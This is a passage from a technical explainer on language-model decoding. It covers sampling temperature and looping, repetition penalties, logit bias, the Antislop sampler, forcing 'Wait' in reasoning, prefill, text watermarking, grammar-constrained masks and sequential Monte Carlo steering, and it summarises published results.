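Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which gives them many chances to get stuck in loops at low temperatures or become incoherent at high ones. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops.

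The evidence on greedy decoding largely supports them. Roush and colleagues found that six reasoning models averaged 30.6 per cent on competition maths problems with greedy decoding and 42.4 per cent with top-p at T = 0.6. Across their two sets of maths problems, 50 to 61 per cent of greedy attempts ended in a loop. At higher temperatures, accuracy with top-p fell to 37.5 per cent at T = 1 and 27.4 per cent at T = 1.3, while top-nσ stayed at about 40 per cent.

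Min-p scored 41.8 per cent at T = 1, significantly better than top-p, although these methods usually perform equally at default temperatures. It had no significant advantage at that temperature on the other set of problems, even though three of the four models tested there were the same.

Heavily compressed models may loop even more. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights stored at 2 bits each. It reports that moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent and cut the share of looping replies from 28.8 to 18.0 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, got only 16 or 17 per cent right at either temperature.

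Within the recommended range, the differences are mostly small. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at 32.1 per cent at T = 0.4 and 0.7, compared with 31.4 at T = 0 (greedy decoding) and 29.5 at T = 1. Each figure comes from 156 attempts, so the peak represents one more correct answer than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also score higher. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, solved 66.7 per cent of a small set of maths problems with greedy decoding and 60.0 per cent at T = 0.6.

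### Repetition penalties

Loops are hard to escape because the model predicts each token from the preceding text, which includes the repetitions. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model gives another repetition a very high probability, and a strict cut-off may then remove every token that would break the loop.

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that are already in the text. Some versions subtract a fixed amount once, and others subtract it for each time the token has appeared. In the soup example, if "hot" has already appeared, a penalty of 1 lowers its logit from 2 to 1, and "hot" and "cold" end up with 40 per cent each. Unlike temperature, a penalty can change how the tokens rank by probability.

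Good text constantly repeats names, articles and punctuation, and computer programs have to repeat their variables. A simple repetition penalty discourages this necessary repetition as strongly as it discourages a loop. A strong penalty can make a model avoid the heroine's name in a story or misname a variable in code.

A more selective method, called DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), penalises only tokens that would extend a sequence already in the text. Roush and colleagues tested it by forcing eight models to write 16,000 tokens without stopping. At T = 1, DRY reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from at least 95 per cent to between 27 and 38 per cent, but an AI judge's quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10.

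They also tried always keeping the top two tokens, so that the software always has an alternative. With top-nσ at T = 2, this cut loops from 75 to 2 per cent. But the software agents sometimes have to type one exact command, and their malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt.

### Why temperature 0 is not fully reproducible

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

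Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits come from an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Batch size changes with traffic, so the reply a user gets can depend on how busy the service is, even though no information passes between users.

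The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if two tokens are almost tied for first place, a rounding difference can swap them, and the model then continues a different text.

The company sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, reports 80 distinct replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, and then began to diverge. When the company changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

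This fix slows generation by 61.5 per cent in its original version and by about 34 per cent in LMSYS's version, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that, besides batch size, the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of argument.

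### Variety and risk, but not content

Temperature and the cut-off rules control how varied a text is and how likely it is to go wrong. They can't steer the text toward a particular topic, tone or set of values, because they don't depend on what a token means. Repetition penalties do target particular tokens, but only because those tokens have already appeared.

The settings can still affect content indirectly by making common choices more common. Suppose one token decides whether a story ends happily, and the happy option has a 60 per cent probability at T = 1. At T = 0.5 that rises to 69 per cent, and with greedy decoding every story ends happily. Raising the temperature brings the split closer to even, but no temperature makes the sad ending more likely than the happy one.

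Sampling settings seem to change a model's measured values very little. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the value orientation of language models, compared temperature 0 with the developers' recommended settings in eleven models and found no significant difference in any of them. Someone who wants more sad endings has to raise the probabilities of the tokens that lead to them, so the software must be able to identify those tokens.

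## What happens when particular tokens are raised, lowered or forced?

The simplest way to choose which tokens to change is to list them by hand. OpenAI's API has offered a logit bias setting that takes a list of tokens and a number between −100 and 100 for each. According to the API reference, values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should make it the only choice.

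A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by exp(b). A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, a bias of 10 by about 22,000, and a bias of 100 by a number with 44 digits. Most useful settings therefore lie between about -10 and 10.

Latitude, which makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon, gives an example of a small bias in *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*. It asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, and "Paris" was the most likely next token at 41 per cent. By the odds rule, a bias of −1 should cut that to 21 per cent, and the API reported 20. Greedy decoding still chose "Paris" because the token "par" was just behind it at 18 per cent, but a bias of −10 removed "Paris".

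### The same push in the wrong places

Suppose a recipe site wants the word "microwave" to appear. The model gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent where it would fit and 0.01 per cent everywhere else. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 50 per cent means multiplying the word's odds by 999, which takes a logit bias of ln(999), or about 6.9. But the bias applies at every position, so it also raises the word's probability to 9 per cent where it doesn't belong.

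| Bias | From 0.1% to | From 0.01% to | Expected unwanted uses in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 13% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 6.9 | 50% | 9% | 18 |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 138 |

The last column is a simplification, because a real model's probability for "microwave" varies from one position to the next. But it roughly matches the results in OpenAI's guide to the parameter, which uses the same word. A bias of 1 often produced no "microwave", 10 produced it too often, and OpenAI settled on 5.

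One remedy is to calculate a new bias at each position. Rearranging the odds rule gives the bias that moves a token from its current probability to a target:

b = ln(target / (1 − target)) − ln(current / (1 − current))

If the token's probability is already above the target, the bias is zero. *Watermarkability* (2026) uses such a controller to give a chosen set of tokens a total probability of at least 99 per cent. A trained add-on first raises the tokens in the set that suit the context, so the controller's bias can be small. Across six test schedules and two models, at least 99.8 per cent of the sampled tokens came from the chosen set.

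The formula gives the size of the push but not the positions where "microwave" belongs. One approximation that takes little computation is to push a token only where the model already ranks it among the likely candidates, as An and colleagues do. In the recipe example, a cut-off at 0.05 per cent would separate the two kinds of position perfectly. Real probabilities won't divide so neatly, and the cut-off also excludes good positions where the model rates the word as unlikely.

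### Words and tokens don't match

The parameter raises or lowers tokens rather than words. The word "time" with a space in front is a different token from "time" without one, so OpenAI's guide bans both to keep the word from following "Once upon a". The model then continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*, so banning one word changed the text from a fairy tale to a poem.

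Capitalization adds to the number of forms a word can take. Some AI Dungeon players wanted to ban "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character died. Latitude found that three of the word's four forms were single tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary. The model had to build the fourth, in lower case with no space before it, from several tokens.

A model can still produce a banned word by building it from other tokens. After Latitude applied a bias of −10 to "Paris", GPT-3 still gave the right answer, but in lower case, as "paris", which it built from "par" and "is". When Latitude lowered "par" as well, GPT-3 replied "France is a country".

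The opposite problem is that many words can start with the same token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning "cat" to prevent "catatonic" also bans every other word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself. Raising the probability of "cat" to get more uses of "catatonic" would mostly produce text about cats.

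Automatically generated lists have the same problem. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes NoWait, a method that suppresses words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but" in a model's reasoning. It finds variants by searching the vocabulary for all tokens that contain one of these words. The search for "oh" also matched "Ohio", so the researchers had to remove false matches by hand. Their list also includes "any", which is part of "many" and "company".

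### Backing up to remove a phrase

*Antislop* avoids much of this by waiting until the unwanted phrase has appeared. It targets the words and phrases that models overuse, called "slop". For example, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in stories by the model Gemma 3 12B as in human writing.

The Antislop sampler lets the model write normally and checks the text as it grows. When it finds a banned phrase, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability at that one position, and samples again. If "catatonic" is banned, the model can still write "cat", because the sampler acts only after the full banned word appears. The method also works on patterns with variable wording, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which it eliminated from one model's output.

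The user sets the strength of the ban, s, between 0 and 1, and the sampler multiplies the token's probability by 10 to the power of −10s. At full strength, this is equivalent to a logit bias of −23. Weaker settings let a banned word through when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user bans "tapestry" with s at 0.2, then asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99 per cent and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.05 per cent. The ban cuts "Tapestry" to 0.99 per cent, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. The sampler's min-p rule removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the sampler selects it.

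Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning, at a logit bias of −100, and with two ways of training the model to avoid the same phrases. An AI judge scored the writing out of 100 and gave the unmodified Gemma model 67.8. Token banning with 8,000 banned patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler removed every banned pattern and scored slightly above the unmodified model.

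DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, removed 81 per cent of the patterns but lowered the score to 54.6. The researchers' method, FTPO, removed 83 per cent and scored 67.5. At each position where the sampler had to back up, FTPO raises the logits of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", above that of the rejected "Elara", and penalises changes to all the other logits. FTPO removed only 66 per cent of a shorter list of patterns from Llama 3.3 70B, which training damaged more easily.

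The comparison is convincing evidence against plain token banning, since a fall from 67.8 to 28 is too large to blame on a quirk of the judge. The sampler's small gain in quality is less certain without human ratings, which the researchers recommend collecting. Backing up also cut the rate of text generation by 69 per cent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000, though few users would need lists that long.

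Backing up only helps with removing phrases, because software can detect a phrase that has appeared but has no position to go back to when a phrase is missing.

### Forcing the word "Wait"

A constant bias of 100 can't force a token at only one position, because it would force that token throughout the reply. The software needs a rule for when to apply the bias.

Reasoning models write a special end-of-thinking marker between their working and their answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning to produce a reasoning model, s1-32B. When s1-32B was about to write the marker, their software suppressed the marker and added "Wait" to the working instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the forced "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

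They also tested whether the word itself mattered, by suppressing the marker twice and adding different words or none. The figures are percentages of correct answers on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond):

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| suppress the marker only | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
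| add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Making the model continue without adding a word such as "Wait" did not help and may have hurt. Repeating "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, but the score had levelled off by the sixth repetition, and too many repetitions could send the model into a loop. The rise, which made the method famous, amounts to two of AIME's 30 problems.

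Later work found little lasting gain. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found in s1's published outputs that accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Wu also added "Wait" twice to the replies of four other models. The best of them, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, stayed at 77.8 per cent accuracy and kept the same answer about 98 per cent of the time. Of two ordinary Qwen models, one gained two correct attempts out of 90 and the other gained three.

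Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened the working further in three smaller reasoning models. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average working grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000 tokens. They got better results by dividing the same number of tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer.

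The decline may not be specific to forcing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared forced long reasoning with cases where a model wrote at length unprompted. In both, accuracy fell from about 54 per cent at 6,000–8,000 tokens to about 48 per cent at 12,000–16,000. However, a model probably writes longest on the hardest problems, which weakens the comparison.

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. The trained model used hardly any more tokens when the limit was raised, and with a limit of 64,000 it scored 30 points lower on AIME than the original model. Forcing "Wait" up to four times recovered none of that loss, and added only 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on a programming test.

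*Oops, Wait* (2026) suggests a reason. A "wait" tends to open a new line of thought if it comes before the model's probability for its answer jumps. After the jump, the model is mostly checking or restating a solution it has already reached. A "Wait" that software inserts at the end of the reasoning will usually come after the jump.

The word's effect also depends on what the model has learned to write after it. A forced "wait" can be routine for one model and very unusual for another. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly learn to write "wait" from training texts and seldom from reinforcement learning alone. One version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained only by reinforcement learning, wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. Another, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, wrote it about three times per thousand tokens.

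### Prefill

A prefill forces several tokens in a row at the start of a reply. This is faster than forcing them one at a time because the model can process them all at once.

The same technique works partway through a reply, where it can end reasoning as well as prolong it. The s1 software can insert the end-of-thinking marker followed by "Final Answer:", which prompts the model to give its best answer so far. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a method called ThinkLess that inserts the marker at the start, so the model skips its reasoning. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the way models interpret "some" and "or", the researchers cut the reasoning off at limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens, then inserted the stop phrase that Qwen3's developers designed for this purpose.

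Forced stopping has given larger gains than forced continuation. The original Qwen3.5-4B often reached its token limit before it answered. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it did so in 96 per cent of its attempts at GPQA questions. Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted the marker and a cue for the answer at that limit, and allowed a few extra tokens for the answer. Accuracy rose by 56 points on GPQA, 14.5 on the programming test and 9 on AIME. The model had often done enough work to answer the GPQA questions by the time it was stopped, but the AIME problems needed more working, which the inserted text could not replace.

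A bias can make the change less abrupt. The software in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) raises the logits of the end-of-thinking marker and the line break when the model has used about 95 per cent of its allowance, so that the model has a chance to finish at a natural point. If the model hasn't stopped by the limit, the software forces the marker.

A prefill fixes only its own tokens, and the model may then carry on as before. Wu tried to cut reasoning short in four models by adding a hint or an instruction to the end of the unfinished reply, but this was not enough to stop them. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, worked for all but the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

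### How much of a shift can text absorb?

Watermarking gives some idea of how far software can shift a model's probabilities before the writing gets worse. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a computer can detect but readers are not supposed to notice.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark made by biasing logits. At each position, the software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the splits and count the green tokens in a text. In text without the watermark, about half the tokens should be green.

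*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) derives that the bias multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by exp(δ). If the two halves start out equally likely, a δ of 2 raises the green half's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. The KL divergence is then 0.33, close to the 0.38 from adding 2 to "salty" in the soup example.

In the experiments, texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green ones on average, or 80 per cent. The share is below 88 per cent partly because the bias has little effect where the model is nearly certain of the next token. For example, "Obama" might have a probability of 99 per cent after "Barack". If "Obama" is red, a δ of 2 lowers that only to about 96 per cent, whereas a complete ban on red tokens would make the name impossible half the time. With a δ of 2, the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the watermarked texts, at a threshold that should wrongly flag about 3 human texts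 in 100,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality in their sample texts, but their main measure was perplexity, which reflects how unlikely the text is according to another model. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that a logit-bias watermark raised the median perplexity of Llama 2 7B's texts from 4.22 to 9.58. In *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), raising δ from 2 to 3 led to a further moderate increase. Some increase is inevitable because the bias moves the model away from its most likely tokens. *Look It Up* also warns that perplexity is a poor guide to quality, so these figures don't establish whether readers found the text worse.

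The best evidence from readers concerns a different kind of watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini assistant. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each match, the token with the higher pseudorandom score wins, and ties are settled at random.

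With two candidates per match, the tournament leaves the average distribution unchanged. In a single match from the soup example, "hot" has a probability p of 64 per cent. Both candidates are "hot" with probability p², and exactly one is "hot" with probability 2p(1 − p), when it wins half the time on average. The total probability that "hot" wins is therefore p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. But a particular set of scores can shift the distribution a lot. "Hot" would win 87 per cent of the time if it alone had the high score, and 41 per cent if it alone had the low one.

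Google compared user feedback on watermarked and ordinary replies across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments, so software can evidently interfere heavily with individual draws without users noticing. But the watermark doesn't consistently favor or disfavor the same words. A word rejected at one position may be chosen at the next, and every candidate comes from the model's own distribution. A steering bias raises or lowers the probabilities of the same words every time, so its effects build up over a text.

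The Kirchenbauer watermark distorts the distribution, but a bias (δ) of 2 is small compared with the bias required to make "microwave" likely. It would raise the word's probability from 0.1 per cent to only 0.7 per cent, while raising it to 50 per cent takes a bias of 6.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested biases of 5 and 10, but they warn that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

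## Why does controlling each token not control the whole text?

A bias or a mask acts on one token at a time, but people usually want to control the finished text. Suppose a text has to follow a strict format, and the model starts it with token A 90 per cent of the time and token B 10 per cent of the time. The model would then complete the format correctly only 1 per cent of the time after A, but 90 per cent of the time after B.

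A format mask blocks a token only if no valid text could follow it. Some valid texts do follow A, so the mask allows A, and the software still starts with A 90 per cent of the time. It must then choose one of the few valid continuations, even though the model gives them all low probability.

Another approach is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every text that breaks the format. Valid texts starting with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 per cent of what the model writes, and valid texts starting with B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. Of the remaining texts, only 0.9 / 9.9, or about 9 per cent, start with A.

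Both procedures produce only valid texts, but texts from one nearly always start with A, and texts from the other nearly always start with B. Masking is a local method that rescales the probabilities at each position, while rejection sampling is a global method that rescales the probabilities of whole texts.

Software could get the global result one token at a time if it multiplied each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid text. This means adding the logarithm of that chance, −4.6 for A and −0.1 for B, to the token's logit. A mask adds zero to both. But computing the chance exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation. Rejection sampling avoids this calculation but takes about ten attempts per valid text in this example, and can take millions when the format is strict and the text is long.

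### How a grammar becomes a mask

Masks are mainly used for structured output, which is text that another program can read, such as JSON. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes how to turn a format into a mask at every step. Willard and Louf start with regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, and convert each one into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for which characters may come next in each state and which state they lead to.

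Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the machine moves to a state in which the number already has its decimal point, so the mask allows only "42" and "1". If the model writes "1" instead, a decimal point can still follow, so the mask still blocks only "A".

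Checking every token at every step would be slow with a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf therefore go through the vocabulary once in advance and list the tokens that each state allows. During writing, the software only has to look up the list for the current state. For JSON and programming languages, the machine must also track which brackets are still open, so it uses a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it once the bracket closes.

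The mask controls only the form of the answer. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 Medium when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, it gave a rambling answer about 1895. With a mask that allowed only "19" and two more digits, it answered 1952, but he was born in 1928.

Even control over a text's form is incomplete in practice. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six masking systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on about 10,000 real JSON schemas, which describe the fields that a JSON text must contain. It found that the systems did not cover every kind of constraint.

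### How masks distort the distribution

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the gap between controlling each token and controlling the whole text in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. When they added a mask that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1.

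The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and the mask allows both. But once the string starts with 0, the mask forces the software to write 00000, which doesn't follow the prompt. In the researchers' illustration, the model's own probability of writing 00000 and stopping is about 2 in 10 billion.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that gives all strings equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other sixteen 1/32.

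Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, uses earlier attempts to adjust the probabilities in later ones. The first attempt uses ordinary masking. After writing 00000, the software adds up the probability that the mask removed along the way. Because valid continuations of 0 had very little probability, it lowers the probability of starting with 0 in later attempts. Park and colleagues proved that with enough attempts the method converges on the global distribution.

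ASAp can need many samples to get close to its target. The experiments used Mistral-7B on 36 problems, most of which involved writing short programs in a restricted language, with 2,000 samples for each. On one problem, ASAp gave the correct program 1,588 times and plain masking gave it 12 times. On another, ASAp was still far from the target after 2,000 samples and was correct 69 times, against 363 for masking. On average, ASAp was correct 38 per cent more often than masking on one family of problems and 73 per cent less often on the other.

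Commercial systems often speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of these systems samples from the local distribution too, so the distortion remains.

### Do format limits harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. They varied the wording of each prompt and averaged the results. These are percentages of correct answers on the GSM8K maths problems:

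| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Three of the four models did much worse with a schema, but the researchers only described the format in the prompt and didn't use a mask. Malformed output caused part of the drop for some models. About 60 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, which a mask would help prevent. Parsing failures can't explain the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies almost always parsed.

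Tam and colleagues also tested "JSON mode", a service setting that guarantees valid JSON but doesn't control the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly in this mode on the task of joining the last letters of names. Every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before it had done any working. With a newer service that enforces a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1 per cent on this task, compared with 83.1 in plain text, but it did slightly worse than plain text on GSM8K, at 91.7 compared with 94.6. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

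Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, disputed the conclusion in a blog post, *Say What You Mean*. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a post on dylancastillo.co, summarises the company's argument that most of the loss for Llama 3 8B came from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a second AI model to extract the answers. It accepts these criticisms but still concludes that structured output can hurt performance.

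Constraining the output can hurt accuracy by leaving the model no room to reason before it answers. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a grammar that allows only final answers reduces what a model can work out. It adds grammar rules that permit free reasoning before the answer, which raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests. In a similar method, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, which turns on the mask.

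In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the mask. They tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats, giving the same format instructions with and without a mask. The instructions alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the change was already significant without the mask.

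Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. This also worked for prose. An AI judge's scores for Qwen3-32B's writing fell by 6.8 points when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely first.

The scores of three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, fell very little or improved when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. But GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points with a mask for XML, although the model did fine with a mask for JSON. Masks can therefore still greatly reduce the performance of a model that follows formats well on its own.

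*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a mask cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the mask allows the correct answer. At each position, the mask divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. The correct answer consists entirely of allowed tokens, so its probability cannot fall.

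This result is compatible with what Park and colleagues found, because it compares masking with no masking, whereas they compared it with global control. In the opening example, suppose that the correct text is the only valid one that starts with B. The model writes it 9 per cent of the time without a mask and 10 per cent of the time with one, so the mask helps slightly. Global control, which samples from all the valid texts, would produce it 91 per cent of the time.

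The proof also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. Lee and colleagues instead tried to recover the answer from malformed output, so a model without the mask could score even when it broke the format. A mask could therefore lower their scores. The right measure depends on the use, since a correct answer doesn't help if the program receiving the reply can't read it.

On the last-letter task, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues let six models reason freely, then had another model, Qwen3-32B, extract the answers with and without a mask. The mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Besides enforcing a format, it ruled out impossible answers, which accounted for part of the gains. When a mask also restricts the reasoning, the proof no longer applies, and they found gains only if the enforced style of reasoning was itself helpful.

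The evidence now favours asking for reasoning first and applying a strict mask only to the final answer. Small models need the most care. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the model may give a wrong answer in valid JSON.

### Keeping several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, approximates global control without waiting for whole texts to fail. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it as a way to steer language models, at a cost similar to beam search. The software keeps several partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

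1. *Extend.* Add a token to each partial text, with a mask if there is one.
2. *Reweight.* Multiply each text's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed at that step. A text that has run into a corner, where the model's preferred tokens are all forbidden, gets a low weight.
3. *Resample.* Draw a new set of partial texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, then make the weights equal again. Promising texts usually get several copies and poor ones tend to disappear.

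In the opening example, about nine of ten partial texts would start with A and one with B. If the format problem shows up at the next token, each A text gets a weight of 0.01 and the B text gets 0.9. B then has 0.9 / 0.99 of the total weight, so after resampling, about nine of the ten texts start with B. Rejection sampling would give B the same share.

Resampling doesn't always work. There is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten texts starts with B, and resampling can't add a text that was never generated. The problem may also appear much later, when all the surviving texts share the same bad opening.

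The weights can include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran unfinished Python programs to look for errors, checked whether the columns in a database query belonged to the right tables, and simulated plans. They used ten partial texts and Llama models with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for the Python task. The molecule scores measure how drug-like the molecules are, and the others are accuracies, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

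| Task | Model alone | Mask | SMC with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| stating the goal of a plan | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

On three of the four tasks, this let small models beat models more than eight times their size. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

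Most of these gains came from the extra checks and from resampling, so they don't measure how much damage masks do. Correcting only for the mask's distortion had no significant effect on the planning task and gave modest gains on the other tasks that used a mask. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be milder in code than in ordinary prose. A data scientist who can run the program should probably start by running it.

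*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* also used SMC to make English sentences follow a given tree of phrases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the match between sentence and tree rose from 12 to about 93 for GPT-2 Large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama 3 8B.

For some goals, simple checks on a partial text can't identify which drafts to copy. The first few words of a review, for example, may not show whether it will end up negative. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained a "twist function" to estimate, from a partial text, how well the finished text is likely to meet the goal. A perfect twist function would give the missing factor from the start of this section, the chance that a text beginning this way will meet the goal.

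They tested it on a small story-writing model, with the goal of generating stories that a classifier was more than 99 per cent sure were toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Using the twist function to adjust the probability of each next token got very close to the right distribution with far fewer drafts. Resampling added nothing in this case, because the adjusted probabilities already accounted for how the story might continue.

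They also compared their method with PPO and DPG, two ways of fine-tuning the model for the same goals. They measured the KL divergence from the ideal distribution, where lower is better. For one-star reviews written by GPT-2 Medium, the best twist function scored 0.55, DPG 0.72 and PPO 1.04. For toxic stories, the same kind of twist function scored 1.11, slightly worse than both. For filling in 15 missing tokens before a given ending, it scored 23.9 and DPG scored 13.3. Learned estimates of the future can therefore compete with fine-tuning, but they also need training, and these were small models writing short texts.

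Developers can also train the model so that the mask has less to correct. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. This improved masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation when the model generates text.

### Sharpening whole texts

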